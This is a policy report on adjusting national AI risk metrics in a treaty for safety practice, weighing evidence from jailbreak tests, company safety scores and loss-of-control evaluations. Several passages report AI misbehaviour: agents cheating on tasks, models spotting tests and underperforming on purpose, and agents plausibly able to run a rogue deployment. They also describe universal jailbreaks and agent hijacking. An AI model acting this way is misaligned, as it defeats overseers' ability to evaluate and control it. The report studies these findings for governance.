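# Adjusting national AI risk metrics for safety regulation and developer practice

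## What a national AI risk metric measures and what an adjustment would change

A national AI risk metric is a number meant to show how much one state contributes to the global risk from artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty could use it to set duties, so that a state with a higher number would accept more inspections, report more or pay more. The metric has to start from a base measure, a quantity that inspectors can count or test. The usual candidates are the computing power ("compute") that companies use to train and run AI models and the capability of a state's best models. A safety adjustment would then change the number according to how carefully the state and its companies handle that compute or capability. It could reflect oversight, meaning the laws, regulators, inspections and penalties a state applies to AI developers. It could also reflect developer practice, meaning what companies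 do to reduce risk whether or not a law requires it.

Governments have only recently begun to discuss a treaty on the most capable models. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards at the General Assembly (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Neither initiative included a rule for dividing duties among states.

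### Why duties might follow contribution

Equal duties for all states are simple but fit AI badly, because a few states host nearly all the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Inspections thorough enough for those states would be wasted on a state with one small data centre, while inspections designed for the small state would miss most of the risk. Harm from a model can also cross borders, so people in states with little AI activity bear risks that companies elsewhere decide to take. Grading duties by contribution to the risk concentrates effort where the risk arises and places heavier duties on those who impose it on others.

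The best-known precedent is climate law's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty to address a global problem but some bear more of it than others. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) traces the principle to the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which states tied it to their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The UN climate convention of the same year left out contribution and referred to "respective capabilities", or each state's means to act. States have disputed the proper basis for the principle ever since. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice accepted both contribution and capability as bases for it in an advisory opinion, but left open whether the principle is binding law in its own right. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) uses the principle in discussing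 AI and human rights, to tie each state's duties to what it is able to do. A risk metric covers only contribution. This matters for a safety adjustment because a state with excellent regulators may contribute less risk and yet have more means to help.

If a power company captures its carbon dioxide, an inspector can measure the difference at the chimney, so a count of emissions already reflects good practice. No instrument can measure AI risk in this way. Compute is an input, closer to tonnes of coal bought than to gas released, so a count of compute is the same for careful and careless developers who use the same amount.

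### Compute and capability as base measures

Compute appeals to treaty drafters for practical reasons. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, more compute generally yields a more capable model, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and inspectors can verify it afterwards. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most use compute thresholds, generally lower than the EU's, ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This ten-thousand-fold range suggests there is little agreement on how much training compute makes a model dangerous.

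A threshold only sorts models into those that need attention and those that do not. A national metric uses the same proxy to assign each state an amount, such as the total compute in its data centres. An error in the proxy therefore changes every state's share of the duties, whereas with a threshold it misclassifies only a few models near the cutoff.

The errors are not small. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons for the same conclusion:

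- Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. Research cited in the article put the gain at the equivalent of doubling the training budget every nine months.
- Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold one.
- Compute spent on running a model also counts. It can improve the model's answers, and it lets a malicious user run many copies at once.
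- Some dangerous models are small. Researchers turned MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, towards finding toxic molecules, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

Algorithmic progress is a particular problem for a treaty that runs for decades. If risk is proportional to capability and the nine-month doubling continued, a unit of compute would carry sixteen times as much risk after three years. Two states with equal compute could also pose very different risks if one trained frontier models and the other forecast the weather.

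Measuring capability directly avoids part of this. Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. But the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording prompts can significantly alter a model's results. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that although a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Capability measures also leave out who can use the model and what obstacles they face.

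The principled alternative would be to estimate risk itself, which Koessler and colleagues define as the likelihood and severity of harm combined. Other industries do this. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues find such estimates still highly unreliable for AI, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A safety adjustment goes against that advice because it multiplies a quantity that inspectors can count fairly well by one that nobody yet estimates well.

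### Gross risk, net risk and the formula

Gross risk is the risk a state's AI activity would pose if nobody did anything to reduce it. Net risk is what remains after safeguards. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Official texts already use both ideas, but for models and systems rather than states. At the 2024 Seoul summit, ministers spoke of the risk that frontier models would pose "absent appropriate mitigations", which is gross risk. The EU's AI Act requires the "residual risk" of high-risk systems to be acceptable, which is net risk.

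A simple formula connects the two:

R = E × h × (1 − m)

R is the state's net risk. E is the base measure, in units of compute or capability. The factor h is the risk each unit would carry without safeguards, and m is the fraction of that risk safeguards remove. When safeguards remove none of it, m is 0 and the formula gives gross risk.

Suppose h equals 1 everywhere. State A has 100 units of compute and safeguards that remove half the risk. State B has 60 units and safeguards that remove a tenth.

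| Case | E | m | Gross risk | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| State B | 60 | 0.1 | 60 | 54 |
| State A, if its safeguards work less well | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 70 |

A ranks first on gross risk, at 100 to B's 60, and would carry the heavier duties, but B ranks first on net risk, at 54 to 50. The net ranking depends on how well A's safeguards work. If they remove only 0.3 of the risk, as in the last row, A ranks first again, at 70 to 54.

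A treaty body would calculate the adjustment from a safety score, a rating of oversight or practice, because it would never observe the true m. In the example, A falls below B only if m exceeds 0.46, so if the score is 0.5, overstating m by just 0.04 would make that ranking wrong. If the score is 0.5 but the true m is 0.3, the treaty body would record 50 units of risk instead of 70, and A's duties would be more than a quarter too light.

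Scoring errors of equal size also distort net risk more, in percentage terms, near the top of the scale. If a state has 100 units of risk before adjustment and a true m of 0.1, a score of 0.15 gives a net risk of 85 instead of 90, which is about 6 per cent too low. If the true m is 0.9, a score of 0.95 gives 5 instead of 10, which is 50 per cent too low. Unless scoring became more precise for the best-rated states, their adjusted figures would be the least reliable in percentage terms.

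The formula makes three simplifying assumptions that could mislead. First, it assumes that risk is proportional to the base measure, but a single model that crosses a dangerous threshold may matter more than a large amount of ordinary compute. Second, it uses a single m for every kind of harm. If misuse and loss of human control each made up half of A's gross risk, and A's safeguards removed 0.9 of the first and 0.1 of the second, A's m would be 0.5, even though its safeguards barely reduced the risk of loss of control. Third, it assumes that the base measure is truly gross. If testers assess a model while its training to refuse harmful requests is still in force, that safeguard has already lowered E, and multiplying by (1 − m) counts it twice.

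### What treaties and drafts contain

No known treaty or draft treaty on AI contains a safety adjustment of this kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as a set of principles that parties put into effect through domestic law. The convention has seven common principles, and according to LexBlog each party should implement them in a way that suits its own legal system. Parties can therefore choose how to implement the principles, but their obligations don't change with any measure of risk.

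The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, is the most recent political text and comes closer in principle to such an adjustment. Its signatories, nine governments and nine companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, affirmed responsibility for all actors "based on their role in this ecosystem" and accepted that incentives can encourage attention to safety. They attached no metric to either principle, and neither the United States nor China signed.

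When scholars and campaigners propose differentiated rules, they usually propose tiers. Ullah and Sohail, in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, propose a binding treaty with tiered obligations. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would tie domestic rules to compute, have an international agency monitor them, and back them with a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text for a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, applies its central prohibition equally to every party. It would require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. It would also divide the treaty agency's budget along the lines of the UN's scale of assessments, which is based on capacity to pay, not risk.

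A few proposals relax a duty when there is evidence of safety. One that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" line only until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions schemes that ban training above a very high compute threshold but exempt models with strong evidence of safety. In both cases, whether a particular project may go ahead depends on the evidence. Neither approach lowers a state's overall share of risk on the grounds that its developers are careful, which would require a judgement about the whole country.

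### Four premises behind an adjustment

The argument for adjusting the metric has four premises: safety practice lowers risk per unit of compute or capability; someone can measure that reduction well enough to base duties on it; crediting the reduction improves behaviour; and the result is fair. A general adjustment needs all four, but one limited to certain duties or kinds of evidence might be justified by weaker versions of them.

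The claim that safety practice lowers risk means that m is above zero and differs between states because their practices differ. The existence of safeguards is not enough to show this, because a company may publish a safety framework (its policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks) and then train and release models exactly as it would have without one. The comparison also has to hold capability constant, since the developers with the most elaborate safeguards may also have the most dangerous models.

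The risk management literature raises the most doubt about measurement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus and reports that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management methods. Scholefield and colleagues cite a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. These findings don't rule out a coarse score that separates plainly strong practice from plainly weak practice, but they count against ranking A below B because of a 0.04 difference.

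An adjustment is meant to encourage states and companies to invest in safeguards by lightening their duties when they do. But they could also try to lower the score without lowering the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits defined in terms of risk may create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and a treaty that lightened duties in return for low estimates would create the same incentive for governments.

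Both giving credit and refusing it can be unfair. Incumbents, the states that already have a large share of advanced AI, are best placed to earn credit because they have the richest developers and the most experienced evaluators. According to Garekar, Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a durable agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. But if no state receives credit, one that pays for real safeguards owes as much as an equally large state that does nothing. Whichever state ranks first, people in B have an interest in the accuracy of A's score because they bear part of A's risk, whether it is 50 or 70.

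## Whether safety practice lowers risk at a given level of capability

An ideal test of the first premise would be to release two equally capable models, only one of them with safeguards, and count the harm each caused. Nobody has run that experiment, and the catastrophes a treaty would aim to prevent are too rare to count. Researchers instead measure intermediate outcomes, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request or how long an expert takes to get around its safeguards. These measurements can show that a safeguard makes an attack harder, but inferring lower risk from them requires further assumptions about who would attack and what other tools they have. Ratings of company policies are even less direct evidence, because they are based on what a company has promised to do.

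### Capability and safety as separate scores

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, gives each model a capability score and a safety score through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four risks: cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of human control. The safety tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists attempts to trick it and how honest it is. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. The capability and safety scores correspond roughly to E and m in the formula R = E × h × (1 − m).

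In the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, some very capable models had a low risk index. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low on all four risks, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest models on the biology tests. The index for loss of control rose sharply for xAI's Grok models, as did the biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan. For three other Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, the indices for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical harm rose and then fell. Developers rarely release weaker successors, so the falls probably reflect better safety scores.

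Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. If m stays the same while E doubles, R doubles. In the year before the report, the highest risk index on record rose by 17 per cent for chemical harm, 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological harm and 50 per cent for loss of control.

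The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similarly weak link between capability and safety by another method. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort and money that companies put into them. This directly supports the premise, since it means equally capable models can differ in robustness because their developers behave differently. However, the attribution is a judgement by experienced testers and doesn't quantify how much a given amount of effort improves robustness.

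The choice of test also affects the scores. Concordia found that 40 per cent of the models it tested refused to answer more than 80 per cent of one set of harmful biology questions, but only 15 per cent refused that often on another set. A treaty body that used the first set would credit more than twice as many models with strong safeguards as one that used the second.

More recent results differ by type of risk, so the evidence has to be weighed separately for each. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold. If the new version also changed the tests, that change may account for part of the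 rise.

### Misuse through a hosted service

Most people use the leading models through a service that the developer hosts, and never have a copy of the model itself. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests and answers with classifiers (smaller models trained to detect dangerous content), ban accounts, and fix weaknesses as they are found. Developers have the most control in this setting, and researchers have the best evidence about it.

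UK AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that make a model answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. They compared two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to obtain answers about biological misuse. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new technique. Yet the testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined. Once a jailbreak works, the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

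Making a system take forty times as much effort to break does not necessarily cut the risk to one-fortieth, because the reduction depends on how long attackers persist. If nine in ten would-be attackers give up within an hour, the second system's safeguards would stop at least 90 per cent of them, and m would be at least 0.9. If the only attackers who matter are patient experts, the same safeguards would take them a day's work to get past and would stop almost nobody, so m would be close to zero. The testers' measurements would be the same in both cases.

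Later tests found large differences between companies' safeguards. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, but the models may have differed in capability. All four developers are American, so safeguards can vary a great deal within one country.

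Testers can hold capability fixed by varying the safeguards on a single model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers some variants with the full safeguards of the public product, some without the biological classifiers, and one with no biological safeguards. When asked for help in evading screening, the variants with full safeguards always refused, but an early variant without classifiers rarely did. On this task, nearly all the protection came from the classifiers rather than from the model's own training to refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without classifiers.

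This comes close to directly measuring a safeguard's effect at constant capability, and the effect was large. But an inspector who tested only the public product would have scored it the same before and after the fix, because the product refused every time. The fix added a second layer of protection that matters only if the first fails.

Even a precise measurement does not yield a single value of m. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes how often one attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the rate for biological misuse is 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later. If each attempt were independent of the last, the safeguards would stop the following shares of attackers:

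| Attempts per attacker | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 10 | 75% | 53% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.2% |

Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and companies ban accounts. The calculation still shows how much m depends on the attacker's persistence. For GPT-6.2 Astra, m falls from 0.97 to 0.05 with no change in the model or its safeguards. The ranking is more stable, because GPT-6.2 Astra stays ahead in every row.

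A model's results can also change after release. SecureBio regularly runs BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, on models from ten developers. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' results were steady over a month, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. That change may have been an improvement for users, but for a treaty body it means that a score from one month may not describe the model in the next.

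Attackers can also switch to a weaker model, so one company's safeguards may move some of the risk elsewhere instead of removing it. UK AISI expects the protection from safeguards to be temporary, because the cost of developing a model with any given capability falls quickly and less careful developers eventually catch up. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. There is strong evidence that developer practice makes hosted models harder to misuse, but much less evidence on how much harm this prevents. Some of the benefit lasts only until a poorly defended model reaches the same capability.

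### Misuse of openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. UK AISI reports that users can then cheaply remove the model's refusal training and switch off any classifiers. The developer cannot repair copies that others have downloaded. The original safeguards may still deter people who run the model unmodified, but their m is close to zero against anyone willing to remove them.

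This complicates the US government's comparisons of American and Chinese models, because the leading Chinese models it tested were open and most of the American ones were not. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests, against 5 to 12 per cent for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

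The American group included gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, so openness alone may not explain the gap. DeepSeek's best model was weaker than the best US model on almost every benchmark, so the comparison didn't hold capability constant. But capability had little to do with robustness in UK AISI's data, so DeepSeek's weaker capability is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open model whose cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the American models in the safeguard tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology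 questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. A score based only on openly malicious requests would have made its safeguards look much stronger than they were.

CAISI is also a government body scoring a rival country's companies, and its parent institute describes it as a key element in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Results from Concordia, a Chinese organisation, offer some reassurance, since it also found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resistance to jailbreaks. However, it found that open and closed models were broadly similar in safety across the wider market, which a comparison of a few leading models would not show.

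The test conditions also differed. CAISI tested the American models with the classifiers and other system-level safeguards that the public encounters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards, as someone who downloaded them might, and did not test Z.ai's hosted service. This is a reasonable way to measure the risk from a downloaded copy, but the results reflect both the quality of Z.ai's safeguards and its decision to publish the weights. A risk metric should count that decision as part of developer practice, because it determines whether the safeguards can stay in place.

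A less capable model with weak safeguards may carry less risk than a stronger, better-defended one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps with system-level safeguards switched off. If base risk were measured by steps completed and Kimi K3's safeguards removed none of it (m = 0), the US models would have the lower net risk only if their safeguards removed more than 40 per cent of theirs.

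The result is different on a second test in the same assessment. The most capable US models built exploits that could run any code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. If this test is the base measure, only perfect safeguards would bring the US models down to Kimi K3's level. The testers also left the models' trained refusals in place, at least for the US models that CAISI used in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Those capability scores therefore already reflect some of the effect of safeguards, and adjusting them for safeguards would count part of that effect twice.

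Developers of open models can still reduce risk before release. UK AISI mentions early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, though how well this works in practice is unclear. Developers can also choose what to release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even then it performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level of biological capability that the company classes as high. A developer that holds back a model after such a test lowers the capability available to the public. This lowers E in the formula, so a metric based on the capability of released models would already reflect it without a safety adjustment.

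### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model much like an open one. The developer's classifiers don't monitor the stolen copy, and the thief can remove its training to refuse. The value of every safeguard on a hosted service therefore depends on the security of the weights. If those safeguards remove 0.9 of the misuse risk but there is a 0.3 chance that a malicious group steals the weights and faces no safeguards, the expected m falls to 0.63.

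*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that company safety frameworks plan for theft of model weights as well as misuse of hosted services and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The post argues that if rivals could immediately steal models that greatly speed up AI research, a developer could not give safety much priority without being overtaken. It says preventing such theft would require SL5, the highest level on a scale of security against increasingly capable attackers.

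This is a sound argument that good security lowers risk and should count in an adjustment, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much any company's precautions reduce the chance of theft. Outsiders can test a public model for jailbreaks without its developer's help, but they cannot lawfully attack the developer's servers in the same way, and a company that published detailed results would be helping thieves. As a result, there is little public evidence for ranking developers on security.

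### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot easily regain control. Most available measurements are of the abilities models would need for this. On UK AISI's tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by summer 2025, although models still struggled with the later stages. These tests measure E in the formula and provide little evidence about m.

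Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* calls these inability arguments and gives the example of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an independent evaluator. The model had a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes, well short of what it would need to do AI research or spread by itself. The paper notes that such arguments become harder to sustain as models improve. They also give no grounds for a safety adjustment, because a weak model already has a low E.

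By 2026 the argument was harder to make for the most advanced systems. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. The two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies METR examined, so a good record on misuse does not rule out loss of control.

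Some tests do measure behaviour. Gray Swan records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its rates range from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, with Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google, at 8.0 per cent. All three appeared within a week, so models that developers release at about the same time can evidently behave very differently. It is unknown whether less cheating on ordinary tasks means a lower chance of catastrophe.

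The tests themselves are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A low rate of cheating could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it recognises the test. UK AISI had seen models deliberately underperform only when testers prompted them to, but its methods for detecting this became less accurate on a harder task with a larger model. There is some evidence that developer practice changes behaviour relevant to loss of control, but hardly any on how much this lowers the risk.

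### A number, a range or a ranking

AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Several companies faced it in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They were unsure how large the risk was before safeguards, so they could not have known what fraction the safeguards removed. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out open questions about how to model AI risk quantitatively, based partly on a workshop of 22 experts.

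Experts could therefore estimate m only as a wide range, not as a single number. Suppose that each of the four pathways makes up a quarter of State A's gross risk of 100, and that a panel of experts puts m at 0.5 to 0.9 for misuse of hosted models, 0 to 0.1 for open models, and 0 to 0.5 for both theft and loss of control. A's overall m would then be between 0.125 and 0.5, and its net risk between 50 and 87.5. State B's net risk of 54 falls inside that range, so the panel could not say which state poses more risk.

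The range also depends on the weight given to each pathway. If misuse of hosted models made up 70 per cent of A's gross risk and each of the other pathways 10 per cent, A's net risk would lie between 26 and 65. Experts are unlikely to agree on those weights when they disagree so widely about the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within the next few decades with expert estimates of a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

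A ranking requires less evidence than a numerical estimate, and the evidence on misuse of hosted models can support one. Testers can distinguish a model whose safeguards break in ten minutes from one whose safeguards take an expert seven hours to break, even though they cannot convert either time into a fraction of risk removed. Such a ranking should use broad bands, cover one type of harm at a time, and expire within months unless testers renew it. Open models whose safeguards users can remove belong in the lowest band for misuse. For theft and loss of control, public evidence does not yet support even a ranking, so a cautious treaty body would leave m at zero for both.

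## Scoring developers and crediting the result to a state

Several organisations already score AI companies on safety, and a treaty body could borrow their methods. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scores what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has experts grade companies on a wider range of evidence, including how their models perform on safety tests. Neither organisation designed its scores to set a state's duties. Turning them into a national figure requires further choices, some of which matter more than the scores.

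### Scoring what companies promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them against a stated tolerance, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. Companies received between 0 per cent (no mention) and 100 per cent (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

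Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between the best-practice score and the median was widest for governance, at 75 per cent against 20, so much of the readily available improvement lies in how companies assign responsibility rather than in the safeguards themselves. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, a treaty body cannot tell from a company's framework what level of net risk the company is aiming for.

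The equal weighting also affects which companies look careful. xAI came joint eighth overall with 16 per cent, but it scored 5 per cent on treating risks, the lowest of the twelve. It made up the difference mainly by describing and analysing risks. Treatment is the dimension closest to m, the fraction of risk that safeguards remove, because identifying a risk does not by itself reduce it.

The study covers commitments and not conduct, which is its main limitation. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published account of a model's testing) although its framework promised to share evaluation results. The scores may also understate what a company does, since it may do more in private than it promises in public. They also do not measure whether a promised process is any good. A company can earn marks for defining a capability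 threshold and then set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

Two further details would trouble a treaty body. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but states would probably want a rule against scorers rating frameworks they helped to write. Anthropic's top score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

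### Grading a wider range of evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores for an overall score out of 4.3.

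| Company | Home state | Stelling and colleagues, % | Future of Life Institute, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 34 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | US | 33 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | 20 | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | 21 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | no framework | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | no framework | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | 16 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | no framework | 0.47 |
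| Mistral | France | no framework | 0.33 |

No company scored above a C+. The weakest domain was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. This inconsistency is harmless in a published ranking, but it would matter a good deal if a treaty based duties on the letter grade.

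The index also shows that commitments can change quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest scorers, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after, because the grade averages six domains and can stay the same even when a company gives up a central promise.

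Some of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. They include watermarking, user privacy, military contracts, whether a company completed the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A treaty body could drop these without losing much. Keeping the indicator on the superintelligence call would make a state's duties depend partly on its companies' political opinions.

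### How far the two rankings agree

Five companies appear in both rankings. Among them, Anthropic comes first in each, OpenAI second and xAI last. Meta and Google DeepMind swap third and fourth place, with Meta one percentage point ahead in SaferAI's scores and well behind in the index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their own focus on explicit commitments. Broader assessments also count safety research and published test results. Meta's framework has more detailed commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording.

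The two exercises overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Its reviewers still reversed SaferAI's order for two companies, grading Google DeepMind (C) slightly above Meta (C-). The companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the reversal may reflect new text, different judgement or both.

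The two organisations agree much more on the order of the companies than on the size of their scores. If a treaty body used each company's share of the maximum score as m, which neither organisation recommends, Anthropic's m would be 0.34 on SaferAI's scores and 0.62 on the index. Its 100 units of gross risk would then become 66 units using SaferAI's scores and 38 using the index. For xAI the results would be nearly identical, at 84 and 85. The scores could support a few broad bands, with Anthropic and OpenAI in a higher one than xAI, but the choice of scorer would change Anthropic's net risk by more than 40 per cent.

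### Obstacles to scoring conduct

The obvious fix for a score based on promises is to examine what companies do. The index already does this in its current harms domain, which uses test results and incident records. Going much further is difficult because companies hold most of the evidence, models can recognise when they are being tested, and reviewers have to fill the remaining gaps with judgement.

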